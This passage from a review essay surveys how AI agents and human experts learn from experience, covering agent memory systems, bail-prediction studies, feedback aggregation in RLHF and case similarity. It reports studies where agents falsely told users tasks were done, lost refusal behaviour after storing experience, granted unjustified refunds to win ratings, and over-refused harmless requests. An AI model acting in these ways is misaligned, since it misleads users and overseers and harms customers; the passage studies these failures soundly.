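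The third rule combines the first two. With it, the health-records agent did better with 248 records than it had with 1,012. The formula Xiong and colleagues print for this rule multiplies the two tests, so it would delete only records that fail both and leave more records than either test alone. But they report smaller memories than with either test alone, so the agents evidently deleted records that failed either test.

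Deletion by track record needs a good evaluator. When the language model was the evaluator on network intrusion, this rule lowered the success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%. The final memory was also slightly larger, at 1,115 records instead of 1,083, even though the agent was now deleting some, so the language model must have approved more attempts than before while fewer of them were right.

Even if every verdict is correct, a record's success rate depends on how hard the tasks were as well as how much the record helped. Suppose a record raises success on an unusual kind of question from 20% to 50%. The rule deletes it, because 50% is below the threshold, but keeps a record that lowers success on routine questions from 95% to 90%. The rule for unused records also tends to delete those meant for rare situations, because a record that the agent needs for only one patient in 1,000 will probably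 go unused for 200 tasks.

Xiong and colleagues tested a changing workload by sorting the health-records and driving tasks into three types and presenting one type after another. The agents that deleted records generally did nearly as well as when the types were mixed. But no type came back after its turn, so the test could not measure how much worse the agents would do on an earlier type after deleting its records.

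### Experience-following and error propagation

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to a tendency they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They measured the resemblance between two pieces of code, for example, with a plagiarism detector. As an agent's memory grew, the retrieved tasks became more like the current ones, and the agent's outputs became more like the retrieved outputs.

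Similar questions often have similar right answers, so this correlation does not prove copying. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by letting the driving agent retrieve the same records but replacing the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When it stored everything, or whatever the language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened as it worked through the tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation, because a wrong path in memory led the agent to drive another wrong path, which was then stored and misled it again. With the strict evaluator, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

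In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested copying more directly by keeping the final task the same and changing only the agent's experience. They built a simple calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task in one version, then got a similar task in either the same version or the other one, with no notice of any change. In one case, the calendar's field for participants had been renamed from "attendees" to "guests", and the description shown to the agent listed the new name. The agent still filled in "attendees". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

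When the documentation gave only the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, without explaining which end was high, six models succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. With full documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26% to 49%. In 347 of their 348 failed runs, the agents with outdated experience reported that the task was done.

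Experience also made the agents much less likely to check the documentation. Agents without experience searched it every time they had no other way to find the field names, while agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Xu and colleagues preregistered their predictions for most of the tests with full documentation, but not for the others. They designed the changes to be silent, so the figures do not measure how often a working agent would encounter such a change.

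An evaluator that checks each attempt before storing it would not have prevented these failures, because each stored record came from a successful task and was correct at the time.

### Lessons instead of whole attempts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores short written lessons from an agent's past attempts instead of complete records, which are long and full of details that may not matter next time. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, then writes a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The lessons describe strategies to repeat if the agent succeeded, or mistakes to avoid if it failed. When a new task arrives, the agent adds the lessons from the most similar past tasks to its instructions. The system has no step for deleting lessons, so the store only grows.

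Ouyang and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software, the rate rose by 4.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

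Part of the gain came from failed attempts. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were included, a difference of about six tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues added failed attempts to two older systems built to store successful ones, those systems improved little or got worse. A failed attempt may be useful only when a person or a model has worked out what went wrong.

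The judge was correct on 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To find out how much its mistakes mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges of different accuracy. The agent did best with a perfect judge, but its results hardly varied when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' tests, in which a poor evaluator did harm. One reason may be that ReasoningBank never deletes lessons, so a wrong verdict can add a bad lesson but cannot remove a good one.

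*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) re-tested ReasoningBank on WebArena and reports that bad lessons still cause problems. Wrongly labelled lessons entered the store phrased as positive guidance, and retrieval could not distinguish them from sound ones. Agents referred to their lessons about 8 to 12 times per task on average. When a lesson was too general or did not quite fit, they sometimes followed it instead of the current page, took unnecessary steps or stopped too early.

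Chance is another possible source of bad lessons. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which studies whether written lessons let chance influence an agent's next decision, reproduces the instructions in ReasoningBank's released code. After a failure, these instructions tell the model to reflect on why the attempt failed and write at most three lessons, so it is asked for a reason even if the cause was bad luck.

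### Memento and the choice of cases

By contrast, *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores whole cases, $(s,d,v)$, each consisting of the task, the agent's plan for it, and whether the plan succeeded. It keeps every finished case, including failures, although Zhou and colleagues criticise other systems for accumulating cases without selection.

The selection happens at retrieval. In the simpler version, the agent retrieves the cases whose tasks have the most similar wording. In the other, a small neural network learns from past results which cases are worth consulting. For a new task $s$ and a stored case $c$, it estimates

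$$Q(s,c)\approx\Pr(\text{success}\mid s,c)$$

and the agent reads the cases with the highest estimates. It can therefore learn that a case is a poor guide despite similar wording, and leave it unread without deleting it.

Retrieving more cases soon stopped helping. On a collection of research questions, the average score was 59.9 with no cases, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32. Zhou and colleagues also filled the store with cases from four sets of questions, which raised the agent's scores on three unfamiliar sets by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

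A further experiment suggests a smaller benefit. Over five rounds on the research questions, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the learned retrieval and from 78.7% to 84.5% without case memory, so the memory added about two points at the start and one at the end. Most of the improvement from round to round came from something other than stored cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that the store soon fills up when there are only about 3,000 tasks to learn from, which may explain why the advantage did not grow.

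### One-off lessons and stronger models

Systems from 2026 have continued to store failures. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that keeps insights from its successes and failures, lists the situations in which each applies, and keeps separate insights about the tools it builds. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that links each insight to the attempts behind it so that the agent can look them up. The study compares WikiTrace with a version that has only the insights, using a crafting game and simulated science tasks. WikiTrace led by 10.8 points when the agent looked up the evidence after a blocked attempt, but by 3.4 points when it did so as a routine check. Failed runs added guidance that successful ones had not, though their value depended on how the system interpreted the failure.

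IBM's experience with its own products suggests a limit to how far an agent should summarise. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that writes one to three lessons per task, then merges them into a smaller set of guidelines, each with a count of the lessons that support it. Compressing the memory into a checklist discarded most of its value, which lay in one-off lessons about particular situations. Ranking by the number of supporting lessons would put these last. The finding is consistent with Feldman's argument for memorising single examples.

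The right amount of memory also depends on the model. *REM* (2026) tested a memory for programming agents with five models and found that it helped those of middling ability but lowered the scores of the strongest by several points. There was only one run per condition, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, most of the gains reported for ReasoningBank and Memento come from 2025 models, and current models may gain less from the same records or do worse with them. A stored attempt by a weaker model, or by the same model in a poor run, may distract a strong model from a better solution it would have found unaided.

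### When experience makes an agent less safe

An agent can become more capable through experience but also less careful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean learning that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction. They had a programming agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

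In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models a set of past cases from sales, customer service, medicine or finance, with the feedback each had received, and then a new request to handle. More than 60% of the time, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback, at the expense of the customer or the business. In a medical example, an agent whose reassuring advice had earned good feedback told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the past cases, none of the models made such a choice. The researchers wrote these cases by hand, so the experiment shows that a misleading record can sway an agent, but not how often one would arise in practice.

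They also ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds with a memory that filled up as it worked. It was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. This was one agent, tested on ten requests at a time, but it illustrates how a single stored success can change later decisions. The same sensitivity would be useful if the single record were of the torn aorta.

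Telling the agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently helped somewhat. Harmful choices in the second experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. In the programming test, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with ReasoningBank and one other memory system. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. With the system other than ReasoningBank, they tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, and compliance rose for every model on every set. On one set of web tasks, compliance rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

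Longer input alone might have made the agent less safe, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. In this test, which used ReasoningBank, GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful web requests before learning, 51% with the stored experience and 38% with the extra instructions. The increase evidently came from the content of the experience, which consisted of examples of carrying out tasks. Each example was harmless, but retrieving more of them made the agent less safe.

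A store of attempts at harmless tasks has no example in which the right decision was to refuse. Failed attempts do not provide one, because failing to book a hotel teaches the agent how to book one next time. When Zhao and colleagues let agents also store refusals of harmful requests, the agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests too, so they had not learned well enough when to refuse.

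Researchers could easily establish most of the successes and failures in these studies because they could compare the agent's output with a correct database answer, a recorded path or a known type of attack. The refund agent had only the customer's rating, which measured whether the customer was pleased, not whether the refund was justified. A better retention rule would not have corrected this, because the refund was among the agent's highest-rated cases.

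## Where the verdict comes from

The refund agent learned the wrong lesson from its customers' ratings. The other learners described so far also depend on verdicts from outside, such as the expert table in Maathuis's experiment or the lenient language model in some of the agent studies. A good source of verdicts is often hard to find for decisions that call for judgement.

### When practice produces skill

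*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) tries to explain why some professionals have excellent intuitions and others have poor ones that feel just as convincing. The two psychologists came to the subject from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. Gary Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go, and used it if they saw no problem. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

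They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues the expert can notice reliably predict what happens next. The expert must also have the chance to learn these cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular babies, the nurses described cues, including some that were not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Their work met both conditions, since infections have early signs and a nurse soon found out whether she had been right.

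Kahneman's early work in the Israeli army did not meet the first condition. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt he knew each of them well. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone has learned from experience.

Research on predicting crime gives some support to the verdict claim, that a learner has to find out whether it was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of AI in the courts (*Man and Machine*, 2026) discusses experiments in which members of the public predicted whether offenders would reoffend. People did relatively well in a study where they learned immediately whether each prediction was correct, and considerably worse in studies where they did not. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the results fit the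 example of the night nurse who sorts patients for years without ever learning what happened to them.

Feedback can also do harm. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Learning Spy, 2015) explains that the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment. Hogarth's example of a wicked one, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him more reason to trust his intuition.

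People can sometimes make an environment kinder. A hospital that telephoned every patient it had sent home would give the night nurse verdicts she now lacks. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, concludes that engineers must build kind systems.

A program needs rapid feedback less than a person does, because it can store a case for two years and still match it to a late verdict. It can also make better use of weak cues by applying them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method was better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. But they also say that an algorithm needs several things before it can replace human judgement, including a body of similar cases and a reliable, measurable criterion of success, so a program still needs clear feedback.

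### Chess, diagnosis, bail and the use of force

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and every game ends in an undisputed result. Over many games, good moves lead to wins more often than bad ones, although a single result doesn't show which of 40 moves lost the game. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master needs about 10,000 hours of practice and learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A program can get the same kind of verdict by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won.

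Skill in medical diagnosis varies from task to task. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review that lists occupations in which experts perform well and occupations in which experienced people perform poorly. Physicians and nurses appear on both lists, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A doctor may be good at recognising an infection that a laboratory confirms the next day but poor at predicting how a patient will cope five years later.

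Court judges appear only on the list of poor performers. In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. A case may take several months, so the judge finds out late whether it was right to release a defendant, and never finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail should have been released.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as an activity that is uncertain but regular enough for people to develop skill, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success. Success here means military success, and commanders may get much worse feedback on harm to civilians. A commander may see an ammunition store explode without learning who was in the flats beside it. Sometimes the harm is unmistakable, as when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by accident in 1988. But even a full count of the dead would not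 settle whether an attack was proportionate.

### The defendants who never get a chance

Researchers call the gap in the bail record the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome a program learns from, and the earlier decision determines whether anyone observes it.

Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical on paper, with the same age, charge and criminal record. In court, the judge sees that 600 of them have a relative with them and 400 do not. She releases the 600 and detains the 400. Of those released, 60 fail to return for trial. Her use of relatives as a cue might be wise or useless:

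| | The cue is reliable | The cue is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who miss court (of 600) | 60 | 60 |
| Detained defendants who would have missed court (of 400) | 200 | 40 |
| Detained defendants who would have come back | 200 | 360 |

*Two possible courts with the same record. Only the first row appears in it.*

A program that has only the paper record learns that such defendants miss court 10% of the time, and might recommend releasing all 1,000. If the cue is worthless, that is correct. If it is reliable, 260 will miss court instead of the expected 100. Another million cases from the same judge would not help the program determine whether the cue is reliable. According to *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), the same kind of gap often hampers attempts to measure whether an algorithm discriminates.

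A program that learns from its own decisions can create this gap and become too strict, even if every verdict it receives is true. Suppose it releases three defendants of a new kind, at least two miss court, and it detains everyone like them from then on. If the true risk is 10%, the probability of this happening is $3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$. Among 1,000 kinds of defendant with that risk, the program would wrongly start detaining about 28, and it would never discover the mistake because it would never release another defendant of those kinds. If it were too lenient instead, the missed court dates would correct it.

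Comparing judges can help fill the gap. Suppose a second, more lenient judge gets a similar mix of 1,000 defendants and releases the 600 with relatives plus 200 of the others, chosen at random. Of the 800 she releases, 160 will miss court if the cue is reliable, but only 80 will if it is worthless. The comparison works only if the court assigns defendants to judges at random, or nearly so. It still provides no information about people whom even the lenient judge detains.

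### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used such differences between judges to compare human decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Their 2017 working paper covers 758,027 defendants who had bail decisions after arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law limits judges to this one risk at bail hearings, so the algorithm learned to predict failure to appear, which is usually what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by "crime" in New York.

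Their program combined many decision trees and used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. In cases it had not trained on, judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

This alone does not prove that the judges were mistaken, since they may have recognised the risk and accepted it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Which judge heard a case depended mainly on who was working that day, so both groups saw similar defendants. If stricter judges ranked defendants by risk as the program did, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have chosen all the extra people they jailed from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third came from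 that group.

Stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and cut missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have made the same cut with an increase of 6.3 points. This is the most secure part of the study because it concerns only the effect of jailing people whom other judges had released.

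The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the program makes every decision. It could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. In this simulation the program also releases some people whom the judges had jailed. Nobody observed what those people would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated it from the behaviour of similar defendants. The gains remained broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

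A second program learned to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing defendants in the order it predicted judges would favour also gave better results than the judges' real decisions. So when judges departed from their usual pattern, something in the case or in their mood had tended to mislead them. This is a reason not to assume that an experienced person's exceptions reflect insight into the particular case.

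### What predicted risk leaves out

A judge may care about more than whether the defendant returns to court, so a program that reduces missed court dates might do worse on something else that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They checked two likely examples and found that their program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. They chose bail because the law narrows the decision so much. They wrote that it would be foolish to conclude that a program could improve sentencing just because it predicted reoffending, since sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse.

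Even for bail, the study reports two main figures, one for a policy that uses the program's accuracy to prevent missed court dates and one for a policy that uses it to keep people out of jail. It reports both because the choice between them can't be made by prediction. That choice depends on how many missed dates are worth a month of someone's freedom, which is a normative question that can't be settled with data from the 758,027 cases.

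In later work that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing human decisions where those mistakes occur clearly improved results, but replacing all human decisions had ambiguous effects that depended on the preferences one assumed. The evidence that judges predict badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that a program should decide for them.

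### Advice in real courtrooms

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from age and eight or so facts about criminal history. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant without payment.

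Random selection solves part of the selective labels problem because the cases with advice and the cases without it contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without payment. If the advice leads to ten fewer people being released and offending, it must also have led the judge to require bail from ten more people who would have offended, although nobody can identify them. The same reasoning applies to people who would not offend. The trial can therefore measure the difference in error rates between decisions with and without advice, even though each error rate remains unknown.

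The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the advice and 69.9% without it, but the error rate did not improve. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. A large language model alone also did worse. These are interim results from one county with a simple score, so they don't refute the New York simulation, but they show that a predictive tool may not improve a judge's decisions.

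Elsewhere, the effects of advice have been short-lived or had little to do with prediction. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025), Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found that pretrial detention in a large Texas county fell by 8.5% after risk scores were introduced, but the effect did not last beyond two months. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with judges using the recommendation to deflect blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Judges may read in the newspaper that they released the wrong person, but they are unlikely to hear that they detained someone needlessly. So the verdicts that reach them favour strictness, much like those of the program that gave up on 28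 kinds of defendant.

New York City also uses a release assessment. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, and the assessment recommended release without bail in 88% of them. If judges follow such recommendations, the court will at least learn more about the people it would otherwise have detained.

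Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied cases in which judges overrode an algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a minority of the 62 judges outperformed it. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Both groups had seen many defendants, so the number of cases alone can't explain why some learned better cues.

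### Good outcomes and right decisions

Even a complete record of outcomes can teach the wrong lesson. A decision may be right given what the person knew and still end badly, while a reckless one may end well. Take the commander who wants to hit an ammunition store beside a block of flats:

| | Nobody is hurt | Residents die |
|---|---|---|
| She checks carefully that the flats are empty | Right decision, good outcome | Right decision, bad outcome: a family came back unseen |
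| She attacks without checking | Wrong decision, good outcome: the flats happened to be empty | Wrong decision, bad outcome |

*An invented example. A learner scored on outcomes is rewarded by column, but the quality of the decision depends on the row.*

Suppose residents die in 5% of attacks after a careful check and in 20% of attacks without one. If a learner tries each method once, there is a $0.95\times0.80=76\%$ chance that nobody dies either time, and checking will then look like a waste of an hour. There is also a 4% chance that residents die only in the attack after the check. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by luck are prone to an illusion of skill, and a program that stores its successes can develop the same fault.

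More data would correct this part of the problem. After about 75 attacks of each kind, a learner would have a good chance of detecting the difference, but nobody should want a system to learn the value of checking from that many attacks. Even exact values for the two percentages would not show whether a 5% risk to the residents was excessive in relation to the ammunition store.

Punishing every bad outcome creates a different fault. A surgeon judged only by how many patients die in her operations can improve her record by refusing the sickest ones, some of whom would have lived if she had operated. A program scored the same way could learn the same policy.

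Alternatively, a person could assess each decision on what the decision-maker knew at the time. This is difficult once the person knows the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which jurors or judges showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Reviewers could avoid this by assessing the file before learning how the case ended. They would then be judging the decision rather than luck, but the system would be learning what the reviewers think.

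### What an average of human verdicts discards

Developers of language models already train them on human verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the developers then train the original model to earn high scores. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal scholar's study of these methods, points out that this lets developers train for qualities such as helpfulness that nobody can define exactly.

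Judgement seems to be another such quality. But annotators disagree for different reasons, and the method treats all their disagreements alike. Some of these disagreements are noise. Kahneman and Klein note that people often reach different conclusions about the same case when they see it twice. They cite an experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from test results, and a simple statistical model of each clinician's own decisions was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Pooling annotators' answers helps when a right answer exists. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

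Other disagreements are about what matters. Suppose ten people rate a decision to operate on Mr B against his will, from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly right). The average is 3.4 if six give it 5 and four give it 1, but also if four give it 4 and six give it 3. A system that stores only the average can't distinguish the first group, which is sharply divided, from the second, which is mildly in favour.

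Comparisons lose the same information. A common reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60% prefer $A$, the fitted reward difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. The difference is the same whether every annotator leaned slightly towards $A$ or six were certain of $A$ and four of $B$. A system that always picks the higher reward will then choose $A$ every time, even though 40% preferred $B$.

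The result also depends on who the annotators are. If 80% of doctors and 20% of long-term patients would approve of the operation, a panel with nine doctors for every patient approves it by 74% to 26%. A panel with nine patients for every doctor rejects it by the same margin. More annotators would make either figure more precise but wouldn't show which panel to use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the phrase "the tyranny of the crowdworker", which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues used for the power paid annotators have over a model's behaviour.

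Votes also leave out reasons. Suppose the three members of a panel agree that surgeons should operate on an unwilling patient only if he would value the extra years and his refusal is not a settled wish. The first member thinks both conditions hold, the second accepts only the first condition, and the third accepts only the second. The panel votes two to one against operating, even though a majority accepts each condition. A system trained on the votes would learn not to operate on this patient, while one trained on the majority's view of each condition would learn to operate. Lawyers and philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox.

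### Repositories of decided cases

Some researchers propose giving AI systems decided cases to consult, much as courts consult precedents. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build such a collection, using legal advice as their example. They started with 33 questions someone might ask an AI system, many of them from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response were appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and which facts affected their choice. For a question from the owner of a mobile-game company, these facts included whether children played the games and what data the advertisers collected.

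A language model then writes variants of each question that differ in one of these facts. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and can edit variants that make no sense. The finished collection covers situations that nobody has yet brought to the system, which a record of past experience could not do. Feng and colleagues propose this process without offering evidence that systems with such a collection decide better.

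They caution that a case may make a weak precedent if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm view about it. If a case is ambiguous because a detail is missing, someone can add the detail. But people who know all the facts may still disagree about a case, as they might about Mr B's. A repository that kept only cases with clear verdicts would lack precedents for the decisions that most need judgement. If it also kept the disputed cases, with the range of ratings and the reasons on each side, a system could at least recognise when a question was disputed.

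*Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how a decision-maker could use such a collection. Its method is to retrieve past cases that may be relevant, select some as precedents, and reach a judgement from them. In one version, people select the precedents and decide using an interactive tool, and in the other a language model does both.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues for teaching a system rules and cases together. AI would help draft rules along with examples that illustrate them in different ways, and people would respond to both. Someone who accepts the rule "give significant weight to the patient's wishes" might reject what it implies for a particular patient, and the disagreement would show that the rule, the example or the person's view needs reconsidering. This gives the system more to learn from than a score does. Published court judgments have a similar advantage. They contain many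 more facts than the ruling needs, and a later judge may find that one of these facts matters.

Feng and colleagues want communities to be able to build their own repositories. That avoids imposing one group's verdicts on everyone, but somebody must still decide which repository applies. The hospital's doctors, people with a mental illness similar to Mr B's, and the wider public might each have produced a different set of precedents to apply to his case.

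### Human judges have the same gaps

If these defects rule out learning, they seem to rule it out for people too. A bail judge never learns what the detained defendants would have done, and Jackson could not discover whether he was right about Mr B by waiting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that asylum decisions vary extremely between judges even when cases are assigned at random. They also describe a bail experiment in which a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges, and an older study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. It would be unfair to require better feedback for a machine than human judges have ever had.

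The reply counts against the assumption that long service on the bench produces good judgement, but it doesn't show that machines can acquire good judgement, since judges and machines may both learn badly. People have a source of correction besides outcomes. A judge gives reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal and colleagues can criticise. The verdict on the decision then comes from argument, and it may arrive long before anyone knows the result, or when no result could settle the matter. Machines can use this source too, since a language model can give reasons and receive criticism of them, but a system that stores only a rating makes no use of it.

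Human judges also differ in the mistakes they make. Kleinberg and colleagues could detect misjudgements in New York because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. If every court in the city adopted the same program with the same threshold, those differences would disappear. The program might make fewer mistakes than the judges, but the courts would have lost their best way of finding those that remained.

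## Recognising that two situations are alike

A later judge can learn from the ruling about Mr B only if she sees that it is relevant to the patient in front of her. The ruling won't help if she misses the connection, and it may do harm if she sees one that isn't there. A program with a store of cases can make the same two mistakes, and it has to calculate whether a past case is relevant.

No single way of calculating similarity suits every purpose. Two patients with the same blood group are alike for a transfusion but may have little else in common. Rissland (2006) calls similarity "a Cheshire-cat type of notion" because, like the Cat's answer when Alice asks which way to go, it depends on the goal.

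### Overlap, weights and embeddings

The simplest measure of likeness is feature overlap, the share of features that match between two situations. Suppose a hospital's program has stored two cases. In one, a surgeon amputated a man's infected foot with the patient's consent, and reviewers thought this right. In the other, a dentist pulled a woman's tooth after she refused, and reviewers thought this wrong. The new patient is a man with an infected foot who understands his situation and refuses amputation.

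| Feature | New patient | Stored: foot | Stored: tooth | Crash victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon would operate | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adult | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Able to decide | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Infection | yes | yes | no | no |
| Life in danger | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Permanent loss of a body part | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| General anaesthetic | yes | yes | no | yes |
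| Family in favour | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Likely to succeed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Patient has agreed | no | yes | no | no |

*Four invented situations.*

The new patient matches the stored foot case on nine features and the stored tooth case on five, so a program that repeats the decision of the most similar case would operate. But in English law an adult who is able to decide may refuse even a life-saving operation, so the decision should depend on the one feature that differs between the new patient and the foot case.

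An obvious repair is to give consent more weight. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, the similarity of situations $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=b_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If consent has a weight of $w$ and everything else has a weight of 1, the new patient scores $9/(9+w)$ with the foot case and $(4+w)/(9+w)$ with the tooth case. The tooth case scores higher when $w$ is above 5, so a weight of 6 gives the right decision.

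Then an ambulance brings in a woman who is unconscious after a car crash and will die unless a surgeon removes her crushed leg. She can't consent, but doctors may operate in such an emergency, and nearly everyone thinks they should. With a weight of 6 on consent, however, the program matches her with the tooth case, by 10/15 to 7/15, and rejects the operation. It gives the right answer only if $w$ is below 3.

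Changing the other weights doesn't help. Consent has to outweigh the five features that the first patient shares only with the foot case, but for the crash victim it has to weigh less than four of those five, which is impossible if all the weights are positive.

A third stored case, about an unconscious patient, would solve this particular problem. Splitting the last feature into "agreed", "refused" and "could not be asked" would also solve it, but a designer would do that only after noticing that the difference mattered.

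Designers of newer systems mostly leave the choice of features to a neural network. It turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, after training that gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

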